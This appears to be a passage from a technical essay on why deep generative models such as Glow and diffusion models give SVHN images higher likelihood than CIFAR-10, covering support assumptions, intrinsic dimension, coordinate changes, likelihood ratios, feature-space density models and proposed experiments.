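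A model can make this error and still generate good images. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a million familiar images are equally probable and 100 outliers have zero probability. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability from the familiar images to the outliers, each outlier gets a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than each familiar image now has. The average negative log-likelihood of familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and the model produces an outlier about once in 10,000 samples.

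The imbalance is far greater for real image sets. SVHN's mismatch under the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. If Glow spreads its probability over house numbers in proportion to how common they are in SVHN, its chance of generating a house number is at most 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Moving that probability to photographs would not measurably change the CIFAR-10 score.

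Ordinary training therefore does almost nothing to correct the error. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the likelihood of outliers, which lowered those likelihoods without making images from the training distribution less likely. They conclude that the same architecture can represent equally good densities without the inversion, but that ordinary training does not produce them.

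### What a correct denoiser would do with a house number

For a diffusion model, separate supports would have a drastic consequence. Suppose every SVHN image differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 10 pixel levels, as a root mean square over the 3,072 values. Add noise with a standard deviation of one level. The density of noisy photographs is an average of narrow Gaussians, each centred on a photograph, so at a house number its negative logarithm is at least

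½ log₂(2π) + (10²/2) log₂ e ≈ 73.5 bits per dimension.

Even a distance of three levels would give 7.8 bits per dimension. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 use only 2.35 to 3.70 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, so a correct model would assign SVHN a much lower likelihood than CIFAR-10.

If the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are separate, the correct CIFAR-10 denoiser would have to turn a house number with faint noise into something close to a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing the image by about ten levels to remove noise of one level. Trained denoisers don't do this. In experiments by Goodier and Campbell and by Choi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks restored SVHN images with smaller errors than CIFAR-10 images. If the supports are separate, these networks are therefore very wrong on house numbers, but training doesn't penalise the error because it uses only CIFAR-10 photographs.

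The *DUO* experiment, in which the errors of two denoisers accounted well for SVHN's advantage, does not count against this. Its split of the error requires only that the SVHN denoiser be optimal for SVHN, so it holds for any CIFAR-10 denoiser, even an inaccurate one.

The weak point is the assumption about support, which Zhang and colleagues call "untestable" and which has to hold almost exactly. People chose CIFAR-10's images as examples of ten kinds of object, and people make mistakes. Suppose this process would let in one house number per billion images, and that these house numbers resembled SVHN. The true CIFAR-10 distribution would then give an SVHN image a code length at most 30 bits, or 0.01 bits per dimension, longer than a perfect SVHN model would. SVHN's entropy is almost certainly lower than CIFAR-10's by more than that, so SVHN would have the higher true likelihood on average.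 A correct denoiser would then restore house numbers well under faint noise.

So whether the model is at fault depends on whether house numbers have a probability of one in a billion or exactly zero. CIFAR-10's 60,000 images are too few to tell which, because at a rate of one in a billion, the chance that even one of them would be a house number is 0.006%.

### High density with almost no probability

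According to the main rival view, SVHN images might have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but almost never be sampled from it, like points near the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

This idea can be expressed geometrically with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change slightly and remain plausible. Suppose images vary by about 50 pixel levels along k directions and by only 0.5 along the remaining 3,072 − k. Reducing k by one concentrates the same probability in a hundredth of the width, which raises the density by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. An image with 500 fewer directions of variation therefore gains about 3,320 bits, close to the gap of 3,300 measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10 with Glow. Such plain images could together hold just 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the total probability, too little for a sampler ever to produce one,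 and still have higher density than photographs.

A flow or diffusion model can estimate this dimension for a given image from how its density changes as one adds noise. Noise with standard deviation σ spreads the density along each missing direction, where it falls as 1/σ, but hardly affects it along a direction in which images already vary a lot. The log density therefore drops by about 3,072 − k for each unit increase in ln σ. For Gaussian data with variance v along each axis and noise variance n, the estimate of k is

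Σ v/(v + n).

This sum is also the best denoiser's expected squared error in predicting the noise, and the likelihood adds up that error over all noise levels. So, at least for Gaussian data, an image that is easy to denoise has low dimension, and the geometric account describes the same quantity as the loss curves.

A detector can flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is unusually low. Both measures come from one model trained on familiar images, so the designer needs no examples of outliers. But CIFAR-10 also contains plain photographs, such as an aircraft against a clear sky, and the method can work only if house numbers have even lower dimension than those. Since detail adds directions of variation, dimension probably gives much of the same information as compressed file size.

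The first of Zhang and colleagues' three objections to the whole approach is that no detector can separate the two sets perfectly if their supports overlap. This is true but matters little, because if one photograph in a billion were a house number, the unavoidable error would be about one in a billion.

They also show that when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect outliers better than the correct one. They treated a published CIFAR-10 Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted fresh samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from CelebA faces (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). This is possible because the best score compares the density of familiar images with the density of outliers, and an error in estimating the first density can by chance have the same effect as accounting for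 the second.

Their remaining objection is to typicality tests. If a coin that lands heads with probability 75% is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but a typicality test flags it because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the accepted set with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size with slightly more total probability, and nothing in the definition of an outlier favours the original set. In their view, typicality tests detect SVHN because the tests happen to correct for a known error of the models, which give some outliers likelihoods that are too high.

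Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the models. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, a more complete inversion than in any diffusion model tested. (The ceiling of 0.72 bits per dimension on a Gaussian's average advantage does not limit its AUROC.) They then used the same Gaussian differently. They predicted each pixel value linearly from the earlier ones, kept the prediction errors and looked for correlation among them. For CIFAR-10 images the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. Their score is

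Q = d Σ ρ(l)²,

where d is the number of pixel values and ρ(l) is the correlation between errors l positions apart, for separations that correspond to vertical steps in the image. This score reached an AUROC of 0.95.

With the prediction errors of a PixelCNN++, the white-noise score gave 0.83, against 0.16 for likelihood. But for a PixelSNAIL model trained on TinyImageNet, it scored only 0.62 on SVHN, while a two-sided likelihood test scored 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that a failed likelihood test is not clear evidence of a miscalibrated model. Their result shows that a model can contain the information needed to detect SVHN even when it gives SVHN images higher likelihood, much as Bomatter and colleagues found with correlated noise vectors. But it does not rule out estimation error, because a useful statistic can be derived from a model whose density is wrong, such as a Gaussian,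 which is a very poor model of photographs.

### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, attack the test directly. Any invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an image. With unlimited data and a perfect model, they argue, it should not affect which images count as outliers. Density fails this requirement even in one dimension:

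If x has density p(x) = 2x on 0 < x < 1, the density is 0.6 at x = 0.3 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. In the coordinate z = x³, the density is 2/(3x), so the same points have densities 2.22 and 0.74.

The point that looked unusual now looks normal, although only the scale has changed. The coordinate z = x² gives a density of exactly 1 everywhere, so neither a low-density rule nor a typicality test can flag anything in those coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that a map that flattens the density this way exists in any number of dimensions, provided the density is positive throughout a convex region. They can also construct a map that gives each point any chosen density.

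Their maps can be contrived, but an ordinary conversion also changes likelihoods. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale. To convert a stored value u between 0 and 1 to physical light, you raise it to a power of about 2.2, which divides the density by 2.2 u^1.2 for each pixel value. An image with all its values at 0.25 gains 1.9 bits per dimension relative to one with all its values at 0.75, which is more than Glow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average brightness, so this conversion would not necessarily reverse their order, but it would change how dark and bright images rank within each set.

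The argument about coordinates applies to a diffusion model's probability-flow likelihood, but less strongly to its variational bound. The bound applies to images with whole-number pixels, which have probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling a finite list of images doesn't change their probabilities. Heng and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.091 with a bound of this kind, so coordinates alone cannot be the cause. One could still object that using 256 evenly spaced levels is a choice. Storing physical light intensity at 256 evenly spaced levels would merge some dark shades that the usual scale keeps separate, and the merged images would have different probabilities.

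Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so changing coordinates cannot give an impossible image a higher density than a possible one. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, so the disagreement is about the support, meaning which images have nonzero density.

### The outliers that a low-density test assumes

Flagging low-density images gives the highest possible AUROC when the outliers are spread uniformly. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. According to the lemma, the best score for separating two known distributions is the ratio of their densities, here the density of the outliers divided by that of the familiar data. Uniform outliers have constant density, so the ratio depends only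 on the density of the familiar data.

Outliers drawn uniformly from pixel space are random static, which likelihood does detect. Images of house numbers are smooth, and a uniform distribution would almost never produce one. We have no particular reason to expect that a test designed to detect static will also detect images even smoother than photographs.

This also explains why the choice of coordinates matters, because outliers that are uniform on one scale are not uniform on another. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Entropy also cancels, as it does in the file-size correction. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add the condition that the reference model in the denominator should fit the outliers about as well as it fits CIFAR-10. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and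 Wischik accordingly defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method and object to calling it a fix.

A ratio still needs some idea of what the outliers look like. Zhang and colleagues prove that every score based on the familiar distribution does no better than guessing against some outliers. Suppose we draw samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new points fill only two of the four quadrants, but their densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided likelihood test can tell the two sets apart. The proof also covers the white-noise score and DiffPath, for outliers designed to defeat them.

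### Diffusion models of image features

In pixel space, Ding and colleagues found the usual inversion, with SVHN getting higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. They also trained a diffusion model on features extracted by a recognition network and computed the probability-flow likelihood of each feature vector. Such features reflect a picture's subject more than its texture. On the features of a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10, SVHN had clearly lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, as out-of-distribution detection requires.

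Their main experiments use ImageNet-1K as familiar data and four outlier sets: varied web photographs, textures, plants and animals, and images chosen to resemble ImageNet's. They compare the likelihood with two simple scores. One is the distance to the nearest training features. The other, Residual, is the length of the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of variation. The table gives average AUROCs.

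| Encoder | Trained with labels | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DeiT | Yes | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |

Changing the encoder shifts the AUROC by up to 0.31, while changing the score for any one encoder shifts it by less than 0.03. MAE, DINO, DeiT and ViT share an architecture and produce 768 features each, so the differences among them come from training. The use of labels does not explain these differences, since DINO, trained without labels, beats DeiT, which was trained with them.

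Moving from pixels to learned features does not always prevent inversion. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, a task that favors features that capture pixel detail. Likelihood computed on these features separates textures from ImageNet photographs well, with an AUROC of 0.891, but it is higher for iNaturalist's plants and animals than for ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.414. The two simpler scores are also inverted on iNaturalist.

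A medical test shows even more clearly that detecting unfamiliar images depends on the encoder preserving what distinguishes them from familiar ones. Ding and colleagues used tissue images without tumours as familiar data and tumour images as outliers. The likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

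Järve and colleagues trained a Variational Diffusion Model, of the kind Kingma and colleagues introduced, on the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and evaluated it on OpenOOD, a standard collection of detection tests. The probability-flow likelihood was lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, with an AUROC of 0.933. A nearest-neighbour method on the same features had an AUROC of 0.927.

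Their results on other image sets are less encouraging. Each cell in this table gives the AUROC for "near" outliers and then for "far" ones, which resemble the familiar images less.

| Familiar images | Diffusion likelihood | Simple Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.906, 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.802, 0.824 |
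| ImageNet-200 | 0.522, 0.638 | 0.709, 0.772 | 0.816, 0.932 |

On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion likelihood is close to chance at detecting near outliers and does worse than a Gaussian that treats every feature as independent. The problem is probably the density model rather than the features, because a nearest-neighbour method does well on the same features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or needed longer training.

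Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, with randomly chosen depths, learning rates and training lengths, and found that the models that fitted ImageNet features better also detected outliers better. Nobody has shown such a relation for the pixel likelihoods of CIFAR-10 diffusion models. If it holds for good features in general, a better model will improve outlier detection only once the features are good.

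### Whether the features already contain the answer

One can object that the encoder is mainly responsible for detecting SVHN. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labels learns to ignore whatever does not help distinguish its ten classes, including much of the fine texture that gives SVHN its advantage. Even the distance to the nearest neighbours in its feature space is then enough to detect SVHN images. On this view, success with such features is little evidence about diffusion likelihoods, because training the encoder on labels had already removed the difficulty.

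Using the ResNet-18 is defensible because it was trained only on CIFAR-10, with no SVHN images or information about outliers. It departs from unsupervised detection only by using class labels, which DINO and DINOv2 don't need. The density model also contributes, since the diffusion likelihood far outperforms the simple Gaussian on CIFAR-10 features.

However, DINOv2 is weaker evidence than it seems. It was trained on 142 million images, which may include many that resemble the supposed outliers. Its features could separate the sets because its training data covered both kinds of picture. A detector built on ImageNet alone would not have this advantage.

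Feature likelihood also doesn't depend on anything the encoder discards. Le Lan and Dinh consider invertible changes of coordinates, which lose nothing, but an encoder can map many different images to the same features, and those images then get the same likelihood however different their pixels are. This helps when the discarded texture would have made the test less accurate, but it is a serious flaw when the anomaly is in the texture, such as a faint defect on a manufactured part. Choosing an encoder is one way of supplying prior knowledge, so the large spread between encoders fits Le Lan and Dinh's broader advice to state openly what prior knowledge a detector uses.

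### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Testing the model directly requires a distribution whose density is known. One could treat a trained diffusion model as the true distribution, as Zhang and colleagues did with Glow, and fit a second diffusion model to images sampled from it. Comparing the two models' likelihoods on SVHN would measure the second model's estimation error in a region without training images. If the second model favoured SVHN much more strongly than the first, training would be causing part of the inversion.

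Repeating the PixelCNN++ experiment with a diffusion model would test whether the model can avoid the inversion without losing likelihood on CIFAR-10. Training would penalise high likelihood on varied outliers, excluding SVHN and all other images of digits, and the model would then be scored on SVHN. If it ranked SVHN below CIFAR-10 and its CIFAR-10 score stayed the same, the training images would be compatible with either ranking, and the usual one would be due to the network and how it is trained.

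One could test the choice of score by training two diffusion models with the same architecture, one on CIFAR-10 and one on a broad collection of photographs, and using the difference between their log-likelihoods as the score. Schirrmeister and colleagues raised Glow's AUROC to 0.939 this way. A similar rise would mean that the CIFAR-10 diffusion model already distinguishes the two datasets, but that this can't be seen from its likelihood alone.

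Testing whether pixel space is at fault requires comparing encoders on a single pair of image sets. Ding and colleagues tested many encoders on ImageNet but only one on CIFAR-10, and Järve and colleagues used only ResNet-18. Scoring CIFAR-10 against SVHN on the features of MAE, DINO and an untrained ResNet-18 would show how much the result depends on what the encoder has learned. The untrained network is the most useful control because it discards information without having learned from labels or training images. If SVHN also scores below CIFAR-10 on its features, leaving pixel space would be enough to end the inversion.
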